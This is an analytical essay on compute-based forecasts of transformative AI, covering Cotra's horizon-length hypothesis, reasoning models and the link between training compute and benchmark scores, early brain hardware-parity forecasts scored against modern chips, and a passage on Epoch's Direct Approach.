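Epoch tentatively concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. One problem is that horizon length is hard to measure. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years, so the horizons seem to differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. But people learning to run a company also get feedback from every meeting and sale. Nobody knows how to divide the skill into parts with different horizons, or how much each part matters. The alternative is to measure scaling on the task itself, but even OpenAI's researchers have probably made mistakes in such experiments.

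The other problem is that developers can avoid most of the compute that long-horizon training would require. They can train a model on short tasks first and add a small number of long ones, or move gradually from easy versions of a task to hard ones. The formula then overestimates the compute if it uses the horizon of the final task. The investigation does not recommend abandoning Cotra's wide range of horizons, but it leans towards the shorter ones because researchers have so often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

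Training on a mixture of short and long data points can require far less compute than training only on long ones. Suppose one data point in a million lasts a year and the others last a second. The average horizon is then about 32 seconds, in the middle of the short range, and the requirement falls from 2 × 10³⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. If one in a hundred lasts a year, the average is almost four days, which is within the medium range. Cotra tried a similar model in which each longer timescale receives a fixed share of the data left over from the shorter ones. The average horizon was 15 minutes when that share was 80%, and 4.4 years when it was 20%.

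Cotra gave the example of OpenAI's Dota 2 program. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program learned to beat strong players with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. People disagree about whether a transformative model could compensate in this way. Cotra began her research expecting long-horizon learning to account for most of the training compute and ended up very uncertain.

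We can't use success on short tasks to choose between the lifetime anchor and the long-horizon hypothesis, because under both we should expect models to keep getting better at tasks that take minutes. Under the long-horizon hypothesis, though, a long wait follows these early successes, because planning over months requires training over months. To tell the two apart, we would need to see models extend their skills from short tasks to long ones with little extra training.

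GPT-4's few minutes are modest evidence of this kind. The later growth to many hours is harder to interpret, because developers began training models directly on long tasks. In this training, a model may write 100,000 tokens and receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right. By Cotra's definition, that is a single data point with a horizon of about nine hours, almost exactly in the middle of the medium range.

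Reinforcement learning produces far less improvement per FLOP than pre-training, by some estimates a thousand to a million times less, and the resulting skills have been narrower and more uneven than many people hoped. One defence of Cotra's model is that the horizon hypothesis would predict this, since 100,000 tokens of pre-training contain 100,000 learning signals and a single long attempt at a task contains only one. On this view, developers made quick progress because they had barely begun to use reinforcement learning on language models, and further gains will require much more compute.

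The inefficiency is good evidence that long horizons take more compute per data point. But the medium-horizon requirement also depends on how many long data points a model needs, and recent models support that part less well. By Cotra's rule, a model with a trillion active parameters needs about 7 × 10¹² data points. If each were a 100,000-token attempt, generating them would take 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, almost 3,000 times Grok 4's entire training compute. If algorithmic efficiency has improved 3x a year since 2020, converting Grok 4's compute to its 2020 equivalent reduces the shortfall to a factor of 11. At 6x a year, the shortfall disappears. At the central rate of 3x, models have probably learned to do hours-long tasks from far fewer long examples than the pure medium-horizon formula requires. Those tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so learning an unfamiliar field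 over months could still need many more.

The choice of horizon affects the forecast date less than it did in 2020. Alexander writes that the difference between the horizon anchors hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress, but Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. If effective compute grows about 2.5x a year, as Cotra expected after 2025, closing that gap takes almost 18 years. At the 10.7x a year that Alexander observed, it takes a little under seven, provided developers can sustain that pace.

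## Reasoning models and the link between training compute and capability

All these forecasts assume that a model trained with more effective compute will be more capable. This was broadly true of models released before late 2024. Developers then found ways to improve models without adding much training compute, and the largest training run no longer reliably produces the best model.

### Predicting benchmark scores

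Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well different quantities predict language models' benchmark scores. They used 38 models and six benchmarks, covering skills such as competition mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. They split the models into four groups by release date, then predicted the scores of each group after the first using a curve fitted to all earlier groups. This expanding-window method resembles a real forecast because it always predicts newer models' scores from those of older models.

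The curves have the form

**predicted score = σ(a × predictor + b)**

where σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the older models. The table gives the root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Combined benchmark factor | 0.068 |
| Chatbot rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute (logarithm) | 0.102 |
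| Release date | 0.146 |

An error of 0.102 means that predictions based on training compute typically miss by about ten percentage points, so a model with a predicted score of 50% might get 40% or 60%. The combined factor is a single number that summarises a model's results on the other five benchmarks, and the chatbot rating comes from people choosing between two models' answers. Neither helps to predict a model that doesn't exist yet, but their errors show how far predictions miss even when researchers already know how good a model is in general. The error for compute is only one and a half times the smaller of these errors.

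Release date is the worst predictor because developers release small models alongside large ones. Among frontier models alone, it does about as well as compute when Pimpale and colleagues predict scores directly, with an error of 0.125 against 0.119. When they first predict the combined factor and then use it to predict scores, release date does better, with an error of 0.082 against 0.105. We would expect this if effective compute determines capability, because a frontier model's release date reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms, while raw compute leaves out the algorithms. However, Pimpale and colleagues tested each predictor separately, so they never tested effective compute. They also had few frontier models, and some of their test periods covered only two months.

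### Task length and training compute

A simpler analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares METR time horizons with Epoch's estimates of training compute. Models with ten times as much compute can do tasks about five times as long. Compute accounts for 73% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.73). Release date correlates with task length even more strongly.

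The title includes "kind of" because the analysis can't separate compute from algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. A second fit, with only four GPT models, gives an increase of 3.2 times instead of five.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the two by comparing models within a family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and the developers used nearly the same methods for every size. If time horizon depends on effective compute through a power law, then

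**log(time horizon) = constant + γ × log(algorithmic gain) + γ × log(training compute)**

The algorithmic gain is constant within a family, so each family's models should fall on a straight line, and both lines should have the same slope, γ. With one shared slope for all 30 data points, the R² is 0.906. The line flattens for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters varies with model size. Correcting for this raises the R² to 0.949 and gives a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

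This is better evidence that compute itself improves models, because better algorithms can't explain a difference between two sizes of Llama 3.1. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and had only two model families, neither of which contains reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before answering.

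The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress:

**growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth of training compute**

where each growth rate is logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5x a year, close to the central estimate of 3x, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

The simpler regression fits Grok 4 but not GPT-5, both from mid-2025. For Grok 4, it implies a time horizon of about 1.9 hours, close to the 1 hour 50 minutes measured on METR's older task set. For GPT-5, it implies about half an hour, but the measured result was 2 hours 17 minutes. Even with the highest plausible estimate of GPT-5's training compute, the implied horizon is only about an hour.

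### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so researchers need a longer-lasting scale to compare models across many skills. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

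| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 143 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
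| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

GPT-5's training compute could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure given for it is almost the same as the lower figure for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, which fits GPT-4.5's higher figure. With either figure, GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 without a clear increase in training compute. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is a more extreme case, scoring slightly above Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute.

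The Llama 3.1 family gives a rough idea of how much compute a 12-point gain would normally take. Its three sizes score 115, 125 and 129. Meta trained all three on the same text, so training compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest model used about 50 times as much as the smallest. Scores therefore rise by eight points for each tenfold increase in compute, and by less near the top. At the eight-point rate, OpenAI would have needed about 35 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's score by scaling alone.

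OpenAI instead put more compute into post-training, which is everything that follows pre-training. Until then, post-training had used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. With the reasoning methods that appeared in 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI. It also added only about 2% to the cost of training, rather than almost tripling it.

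OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes more time and compute to run through practice tasks, and the methods needed many experiments. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

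Developers can't avoid large training runs this way for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, reasoning training would match pre-training in eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much compute as scaling pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

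### What pre-training compute leaves out

After pre-training, a language model has a lot of knowledge but often answers hard questions too quickly. In reasoning training, the developer uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests. The model writes long attempts, and the developer adjusts its parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. Over many attempts, the model gets better at breaking problems into parts, checking its work and going back after a mistake.

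Training a model to reason takes relatively little compute because pre-training has already supplied most of the knowledge. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the extra training compute for early reasoning models at less than 20%.

A reasoning model also does more computation each time someone uses it. Writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, which limits how much work can go into a short answer. In a long chain of thought, the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 500 tokens and 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000. The training total does not include this run-time compute.

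To measure the combined gain, Epoch AI asks how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to do as well. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of ordinary models from one developer.
2. Find the compute at which this curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Estimate the compute of the ordinary model from which the developer probably built the reasoning model.
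4. Divide the first amount of compute by the second.

On a graduate-level science test, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pre-training compute. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models range from no gain to the equivalent of 100 times the pre-training compute, with a central estimate of about 10 times. These numbers depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. The method also ignores other algorithmic improvements between the models used to relate scores to compute, so it could underestimate the gain from reasoning.

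Epoch AI compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributes about half the gain to the training and half to longer thinking. This probably overstates the training's share, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. When the two models are compared at equal output length, longer thinking accounts for 63% to 92% of the gain, depending on the benchmark.

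### The acceleration in 2024

If reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability, the overall trend should have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for such a change in the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on release. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

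Reasoning models could have caused the bend even though its estimated date is slightly before their release. The confidence interval for that date ends in August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. But the trend is fitted with two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused one, the fitted line would have to start rising faster before they appeared.

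Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. This fit best predicted later results, and it shows a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. In newer data, Epoch AI finds that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6, and that the lines were about five points apart when the first reasoning models came out. Larger training runs are unlikely to explain the faster growth, because most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

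The size of the speed-up depends on the scale. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability at every level, because modelling assumptions determine the spacing. The speed-up looks smaller on METR's time horizons, which show an acceleration of 40% beginning in October 2024.

The speed-up also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on the ECI, METR time horizons and a mathematics index, all of which rely heavily on mathematics and programming. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems where a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected. But a speed-up limited to certain skills would be unsurprising, since developers train models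 on problems that a computer can check.

### Algorithmic progress or a missing variable

Reasoning models can fit into Cotra's framework if the new methods are treated as ordinary algorithmic progress. MIRI, discussing its estimate of 60x a year, compares them to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers would also have counted as algorithmic progress. The compute requirement with 2020 algorithms then stays the same, and effective compute has grown faster.

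GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's compute and scores 24 points higher. If each tenfold increase in compute adds eight points, algorithms would have had to improve about 11x a year to account for the rest of the gain. The same calculation with time horizons and the slope from Whitfill and colleagues gives about 27x a year. Both slopes come from non-reasoning models and may not apply to GPT-5, but the estimates suggest that 3x a year is too low if post-training is included. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review of the evidence is 10x a year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

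| Assumed algorithmic progress since mid-2020 | GPT-5's effective compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 3x a year, plus one tenfold gain from reasoning | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 10x a year | 8 × 10³⁰ |

The last row almost reaches Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP, but is probably too high. It applies the faster rate of progress to all five years, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up only recently. The middle row is more believable.

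A single multiplier also fits the evidence poorly. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did essentially no better than non-reasoning models on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare them, and only slightly better at creative writing or working out where a photo was taken. Comparing individual models can give absurd rates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's review. If that were a month's algorithmic progress, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

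The other reading is that run-time compute is a missing variable. Cotra fixes how much computation a model performs per subjective second, then estimates how much training it needs. If a model can make up for less training by thinking longer, different combinations of training and run-time compute can produce the same capability, and a training estimate that assumes short answers will be too high. In the same discussion, MIRI acknowledges that models with very different amounts of run-time compute may not be comparable on training compute alone.

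Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay for its thinking every time someone uses it. Extended thinking makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The added cost matters little when the model is working on one important research problem, but it matters a lot for a system meant to do much of the world's work. Benchmark scores also tend to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tokens doubles, so each further gain of the same size requires more additional tokens than the last. If most of the recent gain came from longer thinking, forecasters should not expect it to repeat every year. Gains from better training methods could continue for longer.

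Reasoning training is both a new algorithm and a way to replace some training compute with run-time compute. Either way, it makes transformative AI affordable sooner. A tenfold reduction in required training compute brings the date forward by about two and a half years on Cotra's schedule, or by one year if effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate. For tasks with checkable answers, requirements that count only training compute look about one order of magnitude too high, though estimates range from zero to two. Cotra's hypotheses span 14 orders of magnitude, so this correction does little to show which of them is right.

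Models that think for longer still need pre-training. Epoch AI considers it plausible that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 and became useful only at about the scale of GPT-4. If so, a developer needs a large pre-training run before the methods that use less compute will work.

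## Brain hardware-parity forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s scored against 2020s systems

Hardware-parity forecasts are the oldest compute-based forecasts, and they do not account for training. In the 1980s and 1990s, Moravec, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated the trend in computer speed and price to estimate when a machine would match the brain's computing power, and expected human-level AI some time afterwards. Most of the dates they predicted for hardware parity have now passed.

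### Three ways to count the brain's operations

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The programs of the time took about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina takes 10⁹ operations per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives

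**10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ operations per second**

Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children* had been ten times lower. *The Universal Robot*, his 1991 restatement, equates that lower figure to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that he had first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹² operations per second.

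The estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain is as easy to imitate as the retina. Moravec counted the computation needed by very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and simulating each neuron would take more computation.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction, and the result also depended on the quality of Deep Blue's software, since within ten years better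 programs were beating champions on ordinary desktop computers.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and counted signals between neurons for an upper one:

**10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second**

The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to the nearest power of ten. He thought the true number could not be much higher and might be much lower, because many neurons often fire together to send one message.

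Kurzweil uses a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, he lowers this to 10¹⁶ but still expects a $1,000 machine to match it by around 2020.

| Forecast | Brain (operations per second) | Matching supercomputer | Matching $1,000 machine | Human-level AI |
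|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | By 2030 | By about 2038 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | By about 2008 | Before 2030 | 2040 to 2050 |
| Bostrom, lower estimate | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | No date | No firm date |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | No date | No firm date |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2010 | About 2020 | 2029 |

Moravec and Bostrom expected different delays between fast enough hardware and human-level AI. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, so AI research would have to wait until such power was cheap. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to machines as fast as the best supercomputers. He also made what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence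 by 2033 at less than 50%.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined dialogue in which Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. That misreads *Mind Children*, which gives that date for a $10 million supercomputer fast enough to match the brain. Moravec expected machines to surpass people within about fifty years of writing the book.

### When the hardware arrived

The forecasters wrote about "operations" or "instructions" without saying how precise the numbers had to be. Manufacturers now quote several speeds for the same chip, because it can do many more calculations per second on low-precision numbers than on high-precision ones.

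| Machine | Year | Operations per second | Precision | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer of 1997 | 1997 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 64-bit | Not stated |
| Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes | 2004 | Over 10¹³ | 64-bit | $6 million |
| IBM Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 64-bit | Not stated |
| Summit | 2018 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 64-bit | About $200 million |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit | About $600 million |
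| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 10¹⁵ | 16-bit | About $2 an hour |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 16-bit | $30,000 to $40,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card | 2025 | 10¹⁴ | 32-bit | $2,000 |

The H100 price is what Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost implies for each chip hour.

Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true about six years early, and for less money than he expected. Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second within Bostrom's range of dates and three years before the end of Moravec's decade. Summit passed Bostrom's upper estimate in the middle of his second range. In his later paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed a slower doubling time of two years and still expected a supercomputer to pass his upper estimate before 2019, which was narrowly correct. Kurzweil's forecast was about three years too early, since China's Tianhe-2 became the first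 supercomputer to exceed 2 × 10¹⁶ on the standard test in 2013.

These are good results for forecasts of 10 to 20 years, especially since Bostrom doubted that Moore's Law had much predictive power beyond about 2012. They don't show whether the brain estimates are right. In 2005 Bostrom noted that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. El Capitan is still more than ten times too slow for that.

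Moravec's forecast of a cheap machine is a harder test. The gaming card performs his 10¹⁴ operations per second, and its launch price of $2,000 was worth about $1,000 in 1998 money, so he seems to have been right five years before his deadline. That price excludes the rest of the computer, which is a minor objection.

Memory is a larger one, because cheap computers have reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed but not of its memory. He estimated that the brain stores about one byte in each of its 10¹⁴ synapses, and he expected computers to continue to have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. The card has 32 billion bytes, about 3,000 times too few. An H100 has 80 billion, so storing 10¹⁴ bytes would take 1,250 of them, which would rent for about $2,500 an hour.

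Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine was at least five years too early, whether operations are counted at high or low precision. At 32-bit precision, the 2025 card has 1/200 of the speed he expected by 2020. Nvidia also advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 4-bit format, which is a sixth of the speed he expected. Counting low-precision operations is defensible, since Bostrom allowed only about five bits for a signal between neurons.

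The $1,000 threshold is arbitrary, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, uses a more natural one. It calls hardware human-level when a machine can do as many computations as a brain for no more than the brain costs to run. Renting enough H100s, assuming they run at full speed, costs about $2 an hour for Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, $40 for Kurzweil's estimate and $200 for Bostrom's upper estimate. Most people in rich countries earn between $2 and $200 an hour, so if wages stand in for the cost of running a brain, whether H100s meet the threshold depends on which brain estimate is used.

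### Robots and predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Hardware forecasts help predict AI only if AI's abilities improve with computer speed. Moravec's evidence for this link was that AI researchers had only had computers of about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while the power of computers in general grew 100,000-fold. Once researchers had faster machines, programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars on roads.

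In the book *Robot* (1999), Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart, with the abilities of lizards around 2010, mice around 2020, monkeys around 2030 and people around 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2050 as the year by which robots would start to rival human intelligence.

The first two generations did not arrive on time. Most household robots on sale in 2010 were single-purpose machines such as vacuum cleaners, and in 2020 no company was selling a robot that could learn a wide range of chores. Computing speed was not the obstacle, because by Moravec's volume rule a mouse brain of about half a gram is equivalent to 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and ordinary personal computers had been faster than that for years.

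Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He compared their progress to water rising over a landscape, covering arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines have since become fluent in conversation, a form of social interaction, but are still clumsy at handling objects. The amount of text available for training explains this difference better than the amount of computation each skill takes in the brain.

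Kurzweil made far more dated predictions, and the results depend heavily on who grades them.

| Grader | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | Not stated |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | The same set | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

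IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports the first count and calls scoring Kurzweil's predictions difficult and contentious. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged another 12% of the 147 predictions partially correct. The New Atlantis reports that Forbes writer Alex Knapp found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong.

Armstrong (2013) organised the volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil*. According to a companion post, he recruited the first group on the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit page about futurology, and half of the 18 people who signed up returned grades. Each graded statements in a random order. The second group, which worked through a separate volunteering site, graded more harshly. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% correct is well above chance for statements this specific, but a very poor judge of his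 own record.

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also counted predictions as "essentially correct" if they were only a few years from coming true. Scores depend, too, on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the failed forecast about intelligent roads received half the available points.

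Most of these predictions have little to do with brain-sized computers, so neither 86% nor 30% measures how well the parity argument did. A commenter on Armstrong's results made a more relevant observation, that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Carbon nanotube chips were still far off in 2019, but good speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had arrived, some only just in time.

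Kurzweil predicted in Scientific American that by 2029 the software for intelligence would be largely mastered and the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains, which by his own estimate is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The 2025 gaming card is too slow by a factor of 200,000 at 32-bit precision and about 6,000 at 4-bit, so the hardware prediction will almost certainly fail. The software prediction is still open, as is his bet with the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029.

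### Running a mind and training one

Supercomputers matched the brain in 2005 by Moravec's estimate, but nothing close to human-level AI followed. He could reply that AI researchers did not have access to those machines. But hardware-parity forecasts also leave out the compute needed for training.

Training GPT-4 took far more computing power than running it does. Running it at human reading speed takes at most about 10¹³ operations per second, which Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster could roughly provide in 2004. Training it on the same cluster would have taken 67,000 years.

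Hardware parity would not have been enough even if programs learned as efficiently as children, which they do not. A computer exactly as fast as a brain would need about 30 years of training to reach adult ability, and researchers would learn only at the end whether their design worked. Finding a good design takes many attempts, and finishing each one in three months would require a computer more than 100 times as fast as a brain.

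Moravec did see that training and use could be separate. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to learn from huge sets of examples and copy the results into every robot sold. For a human-level robot, the factory computer would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, which is about a seventh of the operations used to train GPT-4. Training Grok 4 at that speed would take about 160 years.

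He never used the factory computer in his forecast, though, and his argument about cost supports the opposite conclusion. If companies can copy a trained program into millions of machines, the factory computer produces much more than one artificial person, and $20 million is a small price for it. For the same reason, it makes sense that xAI spent an estimated $490 million on Grok 4.

### Skill, luck or offsetting errors

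Moravec reported in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), some of the field's founders in the 1950s had expected to build them in only a couple of decades. Dates between 2029 and 2050 look good today compared with either group's expectations. The later dates are close to Davidson's and Cotra's medians, but those are also forecasts, so the agreement doesn't show that the dates are right.

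Some of the success was due to skill. The three writers correctly expected computing to grow exponentially for decades, when others were predicting that the growth would end. Moravec also noticed that the best programs for slow machines were carefully written by hand, while programs for faster machines had too many settings for programmers to adjust and did better by learning from examples. He expected learning to become more important as computers improved, and over the next 25 years it broadly did.

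Moravec's earlier forecasts show the role of luck more clearly. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) suggested that developers could close a millionfold gap in computing power in ten years and achieve human equivalence perhaps by the next decade. Moravec recalls that in the 1970s he had imagined an Apollo-scale effort, which never came. Between 1978 and 1999, he pushed back his date for human-level machines by about 60 years. An assessment of his later dates should also count the 1978 one.

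The choice of price threshold also leaves a lot of room for a forecast to be right by luck. A $10 million machine costs 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, a gap of about 13 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, switching between them moves the parity date by 20 years. Moravec chose the cheaper machine because a robot's brain would have to cost less than a person. That reason has little to do with when a company can afford to train the first one.

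His errors offset each other in two places. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his brain estimate tenfold, but computer prices had been falling faster than he expected, so his date for a cheap machine stayed at about 2030. More importantly, leaving out training made his forecast too early, while waiting for a $1,000 machine made it later. Companies built up the computing power to train large models during the 20 years between brain-speed supercomputers and brain-speed gaming cards, so the wait for a cheaper machine also allowed time for the training he had left out.

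Bostrom and Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. Kurzweil was counting on increasingly detailed brain scans, and Bostrom thought researchers would work out the brain's learning rules. Bostrom also wrote that backpropagation, which adjusts a network by working backwards from its errors, worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If human-level AI arrives near the dates they forecast, it will probably have been built using backpropagation, which Bostrom had considered and set aside.

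## Turing tests and human detection as a check on the Direct Approach

Epoch's Direct Approach bounds the compute requirement using how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's. Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom's comparisons of computers with the brain, it needs no estimate of the brain's speed, but it does need an estimate of how quickly people notice that a machine wrote something. Turing tests, in which a judge talks to a hidden person or machine and decides which it is, give some evidence on this.

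### How long a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least as good at the task. But a model can be competent without seeming human, as when a program plays Go brilliantly in an obviously inhuman style, so the method gives only an upper bound on the compute required.

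The Direct Approach measures imitation by how much output a judge has to see before reliably recognising the machine. In its example, a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

An ideal judge of text would know exactly how likely a person and a model are to write each token. If a person would write the next token with 10% probability and the model with 5%, seeing that token doubles the odds that the writer is a person. These updates add up on a logarithmic scale, where one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

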